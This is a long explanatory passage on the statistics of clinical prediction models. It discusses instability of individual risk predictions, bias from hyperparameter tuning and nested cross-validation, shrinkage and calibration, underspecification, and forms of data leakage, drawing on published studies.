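Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, found this pattern in models that estimate whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They repeatedly trained the same kind of model on new samples and predicted the risks of 100 fixed patients. The middle 95% of a patient's predictions spanned 22 percentage points on average with 400 training patients and 4 with 10,000. The share of models that disagreed with the majority about surgery fell from 6% to 1%, while discrimination and calibration in the test group stayed about the same. The training samples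 came from artificial data modelled on 1,022 real patients, so they may have been less varied than 10,000 real patients would be.

Barreñada and colleagues also varied the modelling method, the definitions of the measurements and the hospital that supplied the data. The average range was then 39 points even with 10,000 training patients, and 11% of the models disagreed with the majority. The bootstrap check holds these factors fixed, so its range is better read as a minimum. Barreñada and colleagues suggest that a model might give no prediction when the effective sample size is below ten. This rule would flag the heart attack patient in the small sample, but not a patient whose predicted risk depends mainly on modelling choices.

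### Does instability matter if the decision stays the same?

A patient's predicted risk can vary without changing their care. Riley and Collins give the example of deciding whether someone who has had a blood clot should stay on anticoagulants. If the relevant thresholds lie between 3% and 20%, a predicted risk of 50% or 90% makes little difference to the decision. In Miller and Blume's analysis of the heart attack trial, much of the variation in the neural networks' predictions was likewise among patients whose predicted risk was well above the threshold of about 7%.

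The size of a change in predicted risk is therefore a poor guide to its importance. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) applied five modelling techniques to 6,087 patients with a suspected clot in the leg. They compared techniques and not retrained models, but their results illustrate the point. For one patient, logistic regression predicted a risk of 36% and a random forest predicted 3%, both above the 2% threshold for suspecting a clot. For another, three models with the same AUC of 0.84 predicted risks of 2.8%, 1.2% and 1.1%. These differed by less than two percentage points, but only the first was above the threshold.

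Barreñada and colleagues argue that clinical benefit across a population is enough to justify using a model, even if individual risks are very uncertain. A hospital has to choose some policy, and one that prevents more harm than the alternatives is worth having even if another equally good model would select different patients. The argument is strong when a programme offers the same treatment to everyone above a fixed risk threshold. It is weaker when a doctor and a patient use the predicted risk to decide about an operation, because the patient may have a different threshold. Barreñada and colleagues accept that doctors should take the uncertainty into account in such conversations.

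The overall benefit may also be unstable. Riley and Collins examined the net benefit of the model developed from 300 heart attack patients. Net benefit increases when patients who have the outcome are treated, with a penalty subtracted for treating those who do not. At thresholds up to 20%, all the bootstrap models were better than treating nobody. Between 30% and 50%, some were better and others worse. Before calling instability harmless, a team should therefore name the thresholds that doctors will use and check the decisions and net benefit there.

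Stable predictions can also be of limited use. *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* (Butler, Spirtos and colleagues, 2026) used information from pregnancy and birth to predict poor mental health in 6,021 English children. The average MAPE was only 0.8 points. A child with a predicted risk of 20% could get anything from 10% to 30%, but that whole range was above the 8% threshold. Butler and colleagues reasonably called the model stable, but its AUC was 0.66 and no child had a predicted risk above 26%. At the 8% threshold, the model identified 94 of the 304 children who later had poor mental health, and it also flagged 656 who did not.

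A low MAPE is easier to achieve when all the predicted risks are low. The median risk in this study was 4%, so an average change of 0.8 points is not negligible for a typical child. A model that gave every child the average risk of 5% would have an even lower MAPE, about 0.2 points from one resample to the next, but it could not distinguish any child from another.

MAPE does not use the outcomes, so an analyst also needs a performance score, which cross-validation provides from patients outside the training data. A large fold spread can also show that training sometimes fails. But if a model gives every patient the same risk, all pairs are tied, so its AUC is exactly 0.5 in every fold and its fold spread is zero. An analyst who chose the model with the lowest fold spread would select this one, even though its mean AUC shows that it ranks patients no better than chance.

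## Does low sensitivity to hyperparameters show robustness?

A model also depends on hyperparameters, settings that the analyst chooses before training, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree or the strength of a LASSO penalty. If the score barely changes when the analyst varies these settings, the result probably doesn't depend on a lucky choice. Some researchers go further and call the model robust, as Kang and colleagues did after varying the depth of their trees.

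### Why the score may not change

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst picks one hyperparameter, lists several values for it and keeps everything else fixed. The analyst then runs cross-validation once for each value, using the same folds, and plots the mean scores. Suppose the team in the invented study tries nine strengths of a LASSO penalty and every mean AUC lies between 0.81 and 0.82. The penalty may really make little difference, but there are other possible reasons for such a flat curve:

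| Possible reason | How to check |
|---|---|
| The range of values was too narrow | Extend the range until the score clearly falls |
| The predictors carry little information | Compare the score with that of a very simple model, such as one based on age alone |
| The score is too noisy to reveal a difference | Estimate the uncertainty of the difference between two settings |
| The score ignores what the setting changes | Plot a measure of calibration next to the AUC |
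| A leak supplies most of the performance | Rerun the whole analysis with shuffled outcomes |

The range of values tested is the easiest to check. A strong enough LASSO penalty removes every predictor and brings the AUC down to 0.5, so if the AUC never falls, the range didn't include penalties that strong. Varying one setting at a time can also miss bad combinations. Gradient boosting, for example, may do well with a low learning rate and many trees, or with a high learning rate and few trees, but badly with a low learning rate and few trees.

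Noise is harder to judge because all the settings share the same patients. If one AUC has a standard error of 0.035 and the scores of two settings have a correlation of r over repetitions of the study, then:

standard error of the difference = 0.035 × √[2(1 − r)]

With r = 0.9, this is about 0.016, so a real difference of 0.02 between two penalties could easily go unnoticed.

Baygin and colleagues suggest checking for a leak by shuffling the outcomes among the patients and repeating every step, including preprocessing. The AUC should then drop to about 0.5. If it stays clearly higher, information about the test patients is probably reaching the training procedure. But shuffling cannot detect a predictor that reveals the outcome, such as a drug that doctors prescribe only after the diagnosis, because shuffling breaks the link between that predictor and the outcome.

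### Why the best score is too high

Analysts often use the same runs to choose a setting and report the highest score as the model's performance. This score tends to be too high, even if each setting's score is unbiased on its own, because picking the highest score favors settings that scored well partly by chance.

Suppose that several settings all have a true AUC of 0.82. If their estimated AUCs are roughly normal, with a standard error of 0.035 and a correlation of r between any two settings, the expected value of the highest one is:

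0.82 + c × 0.035 × √(1 − r)

Here c is the expected maximum of independent draws from a standard normal distribution, one for each setting. It is 1.16 for five settings, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

| Number of settings | Expected best AUC, r = 0 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.820 | 0.820 |
| 5 | 0.861 | 0.833 | 0.824 |
| 20 | 0.885 | 0.841 | 0.827 |
| 100 | 0.908 | 0.848 | 0.829 |

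The column for uncorrelated scores is unrealistic for settings tested on the same patients, but it shows how large the bias can get when the models differ greatly. When all the settings rank the patients in nearly the same order, the bias is small and the curve will also be flat.

The best argument for reporting a flat curve is that it shows how little a lucky choice of hyperparameters could have inflated the score. If every AUC lies between 0.81 and 0.82, choosing the highest can raise the reported score by at most 0.01 compared with a setting fixed in advance. This limit applies only to the settings in the plot. If the team also tried four algorithms and three sets of predictors, and reported only the best combination, the flat curve for that combination does not limit the bias from choosing it.

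*Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* credits the statistician Mervyn Stone with first clearly separating two uses of cross-validation, choosing a model and assessing it. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured what happens when researchers combine them. They simulated datasets of 40 samples, 20 in each of two classes, with 6,000 gene activity measurements per sample. The measurements were unrelated to class, so no classifier could do better than a 50% error rate on new samples.

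Varma and Simon tuned two kinds of classifier to minimise the cross-validated error. The lowest error averaged 37.8% for one kind and 41.7% for the other. In about a fifth of the datasets, the lowest error was below 30%, which would have looked promising, but the chosen classifiers were wrong half the time on 20,000 new samples.

They also argued that this is a general problem. If K settings are equally good, and each estimated error is equally likely to be too high or too low, the lowest estimate is too low with probability 1 − (1/2)^K. With five settings, this is 97%. The formula treats the estimates as independent, so the probability is lower for settings with correlated scores.

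Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, describe tuning as a second opportunity for overfitting, because the choice of settings can overfit the cross-validation score just as a model can overfit its training data. They argue that low variance is at least as important as low bias in a score used for tuning. An error that is the same for every setting does not affect which setting is chosen, but random errors can make a poor setting look like the best. The risk is greater with more hyperparameters and smaller samples.

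### How nested cross-validation removes the bias

In its usual form, nested cross-validation keeps the patients who test the model out of the choice of settings. With 20 candidate settings in the invented study, it works like this:

1. The analyst puts fold 1 aside, leaving 240 patients.
2. The analyst divides these 240 into five inner folds of 48, runs cross-validation for each of the 20 settings and picks the one with the best mean score.
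3. The analyst trains a model with that setting on all 240 patients and calculates its AUC on the 60 patients in fold 1.
4. The analyst repeats these steps with each of the other folds put aside, choosing the setting afresh each time, and averages the five outer AUCs.

The best inner score is still too high, but the analyst uses it only to choose a setting. Any luck that raised that setting's score came from the 240 training patients and does not carry over to the 60 patients in fold 1. The analyst in the invented study already does all the tuning inside each training set.

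Nested cross-validation takes more computing time. By Baygin and colleagues' formula, this example needs 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505 model fits, compared with 100 for ordinary cross-validation of the same 20 settings.

In the simulations by Varma and Simon, nested cross-validation removed the optimism. For one of the classifiers on the random data, it gave an average error of 54.2%, compared with a true error of 50%. For the other classifier, on data with ten informative genes, it gave 35.3%, compared with a true error of 32.0%. Varma and Simon attribute both differences to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That cannot explain the first difference, because more samples would not help on random data. A likelier reason is that leaving out one sample from a balanced dataset puts its class in the minority, 19 against 20, which pushes the classifier towards the wrong answer.

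Nested cross-validation cannot fix preprocessing that used all the patients before the outer loop began. The bias also returns if a team runs nested cross-validation separately for several algorithms and reports only the highest outer score. Each outer fold may lead to a different setting, so the mean score describes the tuning procedure rather than any one setting. A team can check whether the tuning is stable by listing the five chosen settings. If they differ widely even though any two training sets share three quarters of their patients, the tuning is unstable.

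### How large is the bias in practice?

*RobustModelMaker* (Barnard, 2026), a paper on software for small scientific datasets, summarises experiments by Vabalas and colleagues in which this bias inflated scores more as more settings were searched. The inflation was worst with sample sizes in the low hundreds, which are common in clinical research. Nested cross-validation removed it but produced more variable scores.

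The bias can be negligible in a large study. Wilimitis and Walsh predicted deaths in hospital from 41,121 visits, using logistic regression and a small grid of penalties. Nested cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.814, compared with 0.818 to 0.821 for the other methods. All the cross-validated scores were slightly lower than the AUC on held-out visits, and the nested score was among the lowest. With so much data and so few settings, there was hardly any optimism to remove. They recommend the nested method mainly when there are many predictors relative to the sample size, or many algorithms and settings to compare.

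Tuning can also make the model itself worse. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) finds that the damage is usually mild but occasionally severe. In about 10% of cases, the setting that looked best did worse on new data than the default or the first setting tried. Nested cross-validation gives a fairer score for the tuning procedure, but it doesn't prevent the procedure from selecting a worse setting.

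*On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026) compared tuning by cross-validation with tuning on a single held-out group. On small medical image datasets, cross-validation predicted later test performance much more accurately, but the final models generally did about equally well. The advantage in accuracy shrank as the datasets grew.

Some clinical projects now routinely report the nested score. *MS-MLB* (2026), a benchmark for identifying multiple sclerosis from blood samples, reports it alongside the result on a held-out group so that readers do not have to rely on one small test set.

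### The penalty can be unstable when the AUC is not

The AUC can stay the same across hyperparameter values while the predicted risks change substantially. The clearest case is uniform shrinkage, a simple kind of penalty that multiplies every regression coefficient by the same factor, usually between 0 and 1. This makes the predictions less extreme but leaves the patients in the same order, so the AUC does not change. In a model whose predictions are centred on 50%, a factor of 0.5 turns a predicted risk of 90% into 75%, and a risk of 10% into 25%.

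The right amount of shrinkage is hard to estimate from a small sample. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, predicted blood pressure one year ahead in 262 patients with hypertension, using seven predictors. The estimated shrinkage factor was 0.94 (95% bootstrap interval 0.77 to 1.18). With a random subset of 50 patients, the estimate fell to 0.78 and the interval widened (0.43 to 1.21). For three of those 50 patients, predictions using the two ends of the interval differed by more than 15 mmHg.

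They also simulated studies of 100 to 1,000 people with 20 predictors, five of them real, and chose the penalties by five-fold cross-validation. They then measured each model's calibration slope in 5,000 new people. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope means the predicted risks are too extreme. In the smallest samples, some methods produced slopes from about 0 to 5. In large samples, most slopes were between about 0.8 and 1.2.

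Penalties are meant to protect small studies from overfitting, but they are least reliable in those studies. Simulations by Van Calster and colleagues in 2020 showed that shrinkage improved predictions on average, but that the results varied greatly from one sample to the next. Van Calster's group and Riley and colleagues also found that the estimated penalty tended to be too weak in the samples that needed it most. This is probably because, when chance makes the predictors look strong, cross-validation within the same sample favours a weak penalty even though the model is especially overfitted.

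Better tuning can solve only part of the problem. *To tune or not to tune* (2021) studied ridge regression in small datasets. It found that even an analyst who knew every patient's true risk would choose very different penalties for different samples, because some samples reflect those risks less accurately than others.

*Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations* (Martin, Riley and colleagues, 2021) examines whether the problem persists in studies that meet modern sample-size rules. In one simulation with 898 patients, 20% of whom had the outcome, the median calibration slope was 0.91 without a penalty and 1.01 with a LASSO penalty. But the slopes varied more with the penalty, with 95% of them between 0.82 and 1.30, compared with 0.77 and 1.12 without it. Repeating the cross-validation 100 times made the chosen penalty steadier but hardly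 changed the range of slopes (0.83 to 1.29), because most of the variation came from the sample rather than the split.

Martin and colleagues also used ten combinations of fitting method and tuning rule to model death in hospital among 2,590 intensive care patients, the minimum recommended sample size. After correction for optimism, the AUC was 0.73 or 0.74 for all ten, while the average calibration slope ranged from 0.90 to 1.83.

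The two highest calibration slopes came from a popular tuning rule that picks the strongest penalty whose cross-validated score is within one standard error of the best. The flatter the scores, the stronger the penalty it picks. With ridge regression, the rule gave an AUC of 0.74 and a slope of 1.83. With that slope and a death rate of about 11.5%, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% would have an actual risk of more than 25%. Even with all 28,859 patients, the rule gave a slope of 1.26. A team that plots only the AUC would see no difference between this model and a well-calibrated one.

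### Equal scores do not mean equal models

Models with the same AUC and calibration may rely on different patterns in the data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Such models may behave differently when conditions change, and these differences are hard to predict from their scores on the original data.

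A standard model of epidemics shows how this happens. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 when β is 0.4 and D is 5, and also when β is 0.3 and D is 10. Both pairs of values fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second about 30%. More early data of the same kind would not show which is right.

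D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in medical models. They trained ten neural networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting weights in the last stage of training. The AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. There were only 287 images from the new camera type, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but the smaller number did not seem to fully explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the networks had almost identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on the new one.

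A similar experiment with photographs of skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy within some skin types varied more between networks than overall accuracy did. Chance could easily explain the variation in three of the four skin types tested. It was a less plausible explanation in the fourth (p = 0.03), but one such result in four tests is not very convincing.

D'Amour and colleagues varied a design choice as well as the seed when they trained networks to detect kidney injury from the records of 703,782 US veterans. They trained 15 networks, using five seeds for each of three types of internal unit. All 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a 100-point measure of how well they detected injury without too many false alarms. When the team shifted the recorded times of day in the test data and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the scores fell and spread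 further apart. Two networks that differed only in their seed each changed many decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

These networks had partly learned hospital routines, such as when staff order blood tests. Performance on the altered records fell more for some networks than for others, so the data did not fix how much each network relied on these routines. That depended on arbitrary details of training. Because the altered records were artificial, the experiment does not show how much performance would fall at a real hospital with different routines.

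Simple models can have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants occur together so often that one can stand in for another, and each model used a different selection of these stand-ins. The models did about equally well on British participants in a large health study but varied much more on participants from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was 0.135, so choosing the best model for the first group did little to help find a good one for the second.

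Most of these experiments varied only the seed or the choice of predictors. D'Amour and colleagues expected that varying hyperparameters such as the learning rate and batch size would reveal even more differences between equally good models. If they are right, the models along a flat curve may behave quite differently elsewhere, even though they score about the same on these data.

Averaging the models does not guarantee an improvement, because some of them may do badly under the new conditions. D'Amour and colleagues recommend deciding which changes should not affect the predictions, making those changes in the test data and choosing a model that passes. This need not reduce performance. In a preliminary test, a kidney model trained without the time of day did as well on the ordinary test data.

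## How does data leakage affect the score and its spread?

Nested cross-validation keeps the test patients out of the choice of settings, but information about them can reach a model in other ways. This is a form of leakage, which occurs when a model benefits during cross-validation from information it would not have in real use. Leakage usually raises the score, often by a similar amount in every fold, so it may not be detectable from the spread across folds.

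### The same patient in training and test folds

Many clinical datasets hold several records per patient, such as images of both eyes or hundreds of short segments from one brain-wave recording. If an analyst splits the records at random, most patients will have records in both the training folds and the test fold. The model can then do well by recognising the patient instead of the disease.

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, give an example with four people. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Walking speed hardly separates the groups, so a model tested on a person it has never seen would be right about half the time. But if each person has ten recordings and the analyst splits them at random between training and test sets, the model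 trains on recordings from all four people. It learns, for example, that recordings at 0.4 metres per second come from a healthy person, and it classifies every test recording correctly.

Saeb and colleagues found the same effect in real data from the motion sensors of smartphones that 30 people carried. A random forest classified six activities, such as walking and sitting. The leak lowered the error and made it vary less with the number of people and folds. When they split the data by record, the error was about 2%, however many people or folds they used. When they kept each person's records together, the error was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% with 30 people and 30 folds.

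A simulation also compared both methods with the true error on new people. Splitting by person estimated that error closely, while splitting by record greatly underestimated it. The gap narrowed as the number of people grew, because it is harder to recognise one person among many.

Whether having the same patient in both the training and test data counts as a leak depends on what the model is for. If it will monitor patients whose earlier records were available for training, it is reasonable to train on their earlier records and test on later ones. If it will diagnose new patients, all of a patient's records must go into the same fold, which is called grouped splitting.

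*Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* shows how much identity alone can contribute. The researchers used EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to detect depression. A logistic regression had an AUC of 0.9996 when segments were split at random, compared with 0.939 under grouped splitting. The researchers then trained a classifier to recognise people, without using any diagnoses, and took the diagnosis of the person it identified as the prediction. This gave an AUC of 1.000 when scored per person. The signal for depression may still be real, since the AUC under grouped splitting is high, but the random split could not have shown that.

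Satija and Dkhar (2026) report a larger gap in *Predictive accuracy of machine learning and markerless gait analysis for return-to-sport*, a review of sensors and video for judging when injured athletes can return to sport. They give accuracies of 0.66 to 0.73 when researchers held out one whole person at a time, and 0.91 with ordinary folds. They cite one study for this comparison, but they also list 0.66 and 0.73 as the accuracies of two other studies. The figures may therefore come from different datasets, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

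### Steps fitted on all the patients

Even with one record per patient, a leak occurs if the analyst does part of the training before splitting the data. Choosing predictors is especially risky because it uses the outcomes. Baygin and colleagues built an example with 60 patients, random outcomes and 10,000 meaningless measurements. Some of these measurements will match the outcomes of all 60 patients fairly well by chance. Choosing predictors before cross-validation gave an accuracy of 93.3%, but accuracy was 51.7% when they were chosen afresh within each training set, because a chance match among the training patients doesn't carry over to the test patients.

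*Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation* (Demircioğlu, 2021) repeated this comparison on ten public radiomics datasets, using ten folds and seven selection methods. Choosing measurements using all the patients raised the best AUC in every dataset, by 0.02 to 0.15. In a prostate cancer dataset with 100 samples and 7,105 measurements, the AUC rose from 0.854 to 1.000. The rise tended to be larger in datasets with more measurements per sample. Each AUC was the best from many combinations of methods, so even the lower one in each comparison may be somewhat optimistic.

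*Nested Cross-Validation Reveals Performance Inflation in MRI Radiomics for Early Mortality Prediction* found a larger rise in scores, of up to 0.223, for models of survival with glioblastoma, a brain cancer. Models that used only clinical predictors were unaffected, because nobody had used the data to select those predictors.

Scaling, which puts measurements on a common scale, is usually much safer. One way is to subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. If an analyst calculates these from all the patients, the test patients' measurements influence them slightly, but their outcomes do not. *The effect of feature normalization methods in radiomics* found that scaling before cross-validation often changed the average AUC by only about 0.001, and by at most 0.022 for one unusual method. Filling in missing values with an overall average is similar. The danger is greater if the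 method uses the outcome to guess the missing value, because it might then fill in a worse blood result for a patient who died than for one who survived.

Oversampling is a way to train on data where few patients have the outcome. In the invented study, an analyst might add three copies of each of the 60 patients with the outcome, to match the 240 without it. If the analyst does this before splitting the data into folds, each copy in the test fold has a 1 − (1/5)³, or about 99%, chance of having at least one other copy in the training folds. SMOTE, a popular method that creates artificial patients between similar real ones, can also put near-copies of test patients in the training data if it is used before splitting.

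Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, measured the effect in 15 datasets with five-fold cross-validation, repeated 30 times. Oversampling before cross-validation raised the AUC by up to 0.34. The AUC reached 0.90 in simulated data with random outcomes, where it should have been 0.5. Undersampling, which removes patients from the larger group, raised the AUC by at most 0.04.

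### Some leaks do little harm

Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, compared five leaks in the same prediction tasks. They used brain scans to measure how strongly activity in different regions rises and falls together, and predicted attention problems, reasoning scores and age with ridge regression and five folds. The table shows how each leak changed the correlation between predicted and actual values in a dataset of about 400 to 600 young people:

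| Leak | Attention problems (0.01 without leaks) | Reasoning (0.30 without leaks) | Age (0.80 without leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing brain connections on all participants | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Duplicating 20% of participants | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Splitting relatives between folds | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Correcting for scanning site on all participants | −0.01 to 0 | −0.01 to 0 | −0.01 to 0 |
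| Removing the effects of background variables on all participants | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

The harmful leaks inflated scores most where models had the least real predictive power. For attention problems, leaky feature selection made a useless model look moderately good. Rosenblatt and colleagues mention a widely cited article on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people that had the same flaw. A reanalysis found no predictive power once the features were selected properly, and the article has since been retracted.

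Splitting relatives between folds made little difference because most participants had no relatives in the dataset. In a group made up entirely of twins, splitting pairs raised the correlations by 0.02 to 0.04.

Small samples made the effects of leakage much less predictable. With 100 participants from another dataset, splitting relatives between folds changed the correlation for reasoning by between −0.34 and +0.25. Much of this variation was probably noise from using different folds. With 400 participants, the change ranged from −0.12 to +0.13 for single runs, but only from −0.02 to +0.04 for medians over ten runs.

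### Predictors that give the outcome away

Some leaks are in the data before the analyst begins. Suppose a model should predict on admission whether a patient will die in hospital, and one predictor is a referral to palliative care, which doctors often make days later. Every fold contains this predictor, so no way of splitting the patients removes the leak. Old records from another hospital would contain it too. The model would fail only in real use, when nobody has made the referral yet.

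In an extreme case from autism research, Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, examined a system with a reported balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.999. The system used two screening questionnaires as well as brain scans. In the questionnaire data, a "diagnosis" meant a total score of at least four for toddlers or seven for adults. The model received the individual answers, so it only had to add them up. Without the questionnaires, the balanced accuracy was 0.637. It was 0.632 after the team had also closed four other leaks and switched to a better combination of models.

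Marks left by a hospital or scanner can also reveal the outcome. If most people with a disease were scanned on one machine and most healthy people on another, a model can separate the two groups by differences between the machines. Random folds hide this problem because both machines appear in the training and test data. Holding out whole hospitals for testing can expose it.

Correcting scans for differences between hospitals may introduce a smaller leak. Ubaida and colleagues found that including an unseen hospital's scans in the correction raised the AUC of two imaging models by 0.024 and 0.031, even though the correction used no diagnoses. The gain was not statistically significant in the other three models. Such a correction might be legitimate if a hospital could supply its scans before using the model.

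Pretraining can also leak test data. A team might take a language model pretrained on a public collection of intensive care notes, adapt it to predict deaths, and cross-validate it on patients from the same collection. The folds separate training patients from test patients only during the adaptation. Pretraining may already have included every test patient's notes, perhaps including how the stay ended.

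How much this raises the score depends on what the model has memorized. Ubaida and colleagues showed that a network can memorize a good deal about individual people, although theirs was not pretrained. It classified its training participants 30.5 percentage points more accurately than new ones. They could tell who had been in the training data from the network's predictions alone with an AUC of 0.71, whereas the network detected autism with an AUC of 0.61.

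### Why the spread can stay low

A leak that adds the same amount to every score leaves the fold spread unchanged, as does any error that all the folds share. Suppose the AUCs in the invented study were 0.70, 0.74, 0.72, 0.70 and 0.74 without leakage, and a leak added 0.10 to each. The mean would rise from 0.72 to the reported 0.82, but the fold spread would still be 0.02. Intervals based on the spread would not reveal the leak either. Barnard warns that a confidence interval can be narrow even when the estimate at its centre is wrong.

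Leaks can also reduce the spread, because accuracy scores near 100% vary less. With 40 patients per fold, the binomial formula gives an expected spread of 0.068 at an accuracy of 75% but only 0.034 at 95%. A leak that raises accuracy from 75% to 95% would halve the spread, even if the model were no more stable.

Mixing patients' records across folds also makes the folds more alike, and this second effect can be stronger. Each fold then contains some records from almost every patient. If an analyst holds out whole patients instead, one fold may contain several who are hard to predict and another none.

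Geethapriya and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG*, report the spread with and without this leak. They divided recordings from 121 children, about half of whom had ADHD, into 4,173 four-second segments and ran ten-fold cross-validation. The first three models in the table used summaries of brain-wave strength, and the other three were neural networks that used the raw signal. The figures are mean accuracy and fold spread, in percent:

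| Model | Segments mixed across folds | Whole children held out |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 90.0 ± 1.3 | 65.6 ± 4.9 |
| Random forest | 86.3 ± 1.2 | 65.1 ± 6.2 |
| Logistic regression | 73.8 ± 1.6 | 59.9 ± 4.7 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 65.3 ± 2.7 | 61.6 ± 7.7 |
| Convolutional network (CNN) | 75.2 ± 5.6 | 72.7 ± 9.3 |
| Combined network (CNN–BiLSTM) | 72.5 ± 6.7 | 65.7 ± 6.8 |

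For the support vector machine, the leak raised accuracy by 24.4 points and cut the spread by almost three quarters. The 95% interval with the leak ran from 89.1% to 90.9%, far above the model's accuracy on new children.

The ceiling explains only part of the smaller spread. Each fold held about 417 segments, so chance alone would give a spread of about 1.5 points at 90% accuracy and 2.3 points at 65.6%. The spread with whole children held out was 4.9 points, probably because each fold contained only 12 or 13 children, and a model that gets one of a child's segments wrong tends to get many of them wrong. That spread is about what chance would give with 94 independent segments per fold.

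Geethapriya and Pattabiraman conclude that networks trained on the raw signal are more resistant to this leak. The convolutional network's accuracy fell by only 2.5 points, but its AUC on new children was 0.72, the same as the support vector machine's. Its accuracy may have fallen so little because it was worse at recognising individual children.

The leak did not always lower the spread noticeably. The combined network's spread was 6.7 points with mixed segments and 6.8 without. Chance alone would have given only about 2.2 points with mixed segments, so most of the variation probably came from training, which the leak did not make more consistent. A leak can also raise the spread if it affects the folds unevenly, for example when a few duplicated patients land in the same test fold.

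Mixing each person's recordings across folds can also lower the spread while hardly changing the mean. *Non-Contact Detection of Apnea-like Breathing Cessations Using Laser Speckle Pattern Analysis* used reflected laser light to detect when 14 volunteers held their breath. Accuracy was 84.9% with a spread of 11.6 points when whole volunteers were held out, and 87.0% with a spread of 3.0 points when the 69 recordings were mixed across folds. The researchers took the similar means as a sign of stability, which is reasonable for the mean because the method had only one adjustable threshold and could hardly be fitted to individual volunteers. But the second spread is little guide to how results would vary between people. It was also well below the 9 points or so expected by chance with 14 recordings per fold, so luck and the balancing of recording types between folds probably helped to lower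 it.

In the invented study, repeated records could explain the spread of 0.02. If the team had scored 15 scans per patient and mixed the 4,500 scans across folds, chance alone would give a spread of about that size.

### How common is leakage?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan identified 329 papers with data leakage across 17 fields, according to Rosenblatt and colleagues. Leakage is therefore widespread, but this count does not show what share of papers have it.

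Reviews of single fields give a better idea of how common leakage is. Saeb and colleagues examined 62 studies that used smartphones or wearable sensors for clinical predictions, and 28 of them (45%) had split the data by record. Those 28 studies reported a median error of 5.6%, compared with 13.0% for studies that split by person. Other researchers cited both groups about equally often. In radiomics, Demircioğlu found signs of premature oversampling in 5 of 34 papers from 2023.

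Reviews from 2026 suggest that little has changed. Five of the 11 studies in Satija and Dkhar's review used random folds. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence for Parkinson's Disease Detection*, a meta-analysis of tests based on handwriting and drawing, found only four studies that explicitly reported splitting by person, though others may have done so without saying so. *Slice-level vs. volumetric radiomics for molecular subtyping of breast cancer* estimates that 10% to 15% of radiomics studies relying on cross-validation alone choose features too early.

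Combining studies does not remove a bias they share. Satija and Dkhar pooled six studies of readiness to return to sport and obtained an accuracy of 0.92 (95% interval 0.89 to 0.95). If several of these studies had records from the same people in both the training and test sets, the pooled estimate is too high, and the interval does not account for this bias.

### Checks and what they miss

No single check finds every leak:

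| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the outcomes and repeat every step | Predictor selection or oversampling before the split | Predictors recorded after the outcome, scanner marks, pretrained models |
| Keep each patient's records in one fold | Patients shared between folds | Relatives, and patients with wrong or duplicate numbers |
| Refit every step within each training set | Selection, scaling, imputation or oversampling on all patients | Leaks already in the raw data |
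| Check when staff recorded each predictor | Predictors recorded after the outcome | Wrong or missing dates |
| Predict the outcome from hospital and scanner alone | Outcomes that differ between hospitals or scanners | Differences in equipment that nobody recorded |

If a patient has several records that all share one diagnosis, the analyst should shuffle the diagnoses between patients, giving all of a patient's records the same new diagnosis. A model that recognises patients will then still score well when their records are split across folds, which exposes the leak. Shuffling record by record would hide the leak, because recognising a patient would no longer help the model predict the label.

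The analyst should also average over many shuffles of the labels, because with 60 outcomes among 300 patients, a single shuffle could easily give an AUC anywhere from 0.42 to 0.58 by chance. Even the average may not be 0.5 when there is no leak. *When Wellness Stress Detection Enters Healthcare Workflows* shuffled stress labels within each person and obtained AUCs of about 0.48 in two datasets but 0.298 in a third, where people differed greatly in how often they were stressed. In such data, a leak that raised the shuffled score from 0.30 to 0.50 would make the result look free of leakage.

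Grouped splitting works only if the patient numbers are correct. *Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG Using Asymmetry-Aware Spectral Features* describes a dataset that reused the same numbers across diagnostic groups, so the researchers had to combine number and diagnosis to identify each person. If instead one patient has two numbers, that person's data could end up in both the training and test folds. Searching for nearly identical records can catch some of these duplicates.

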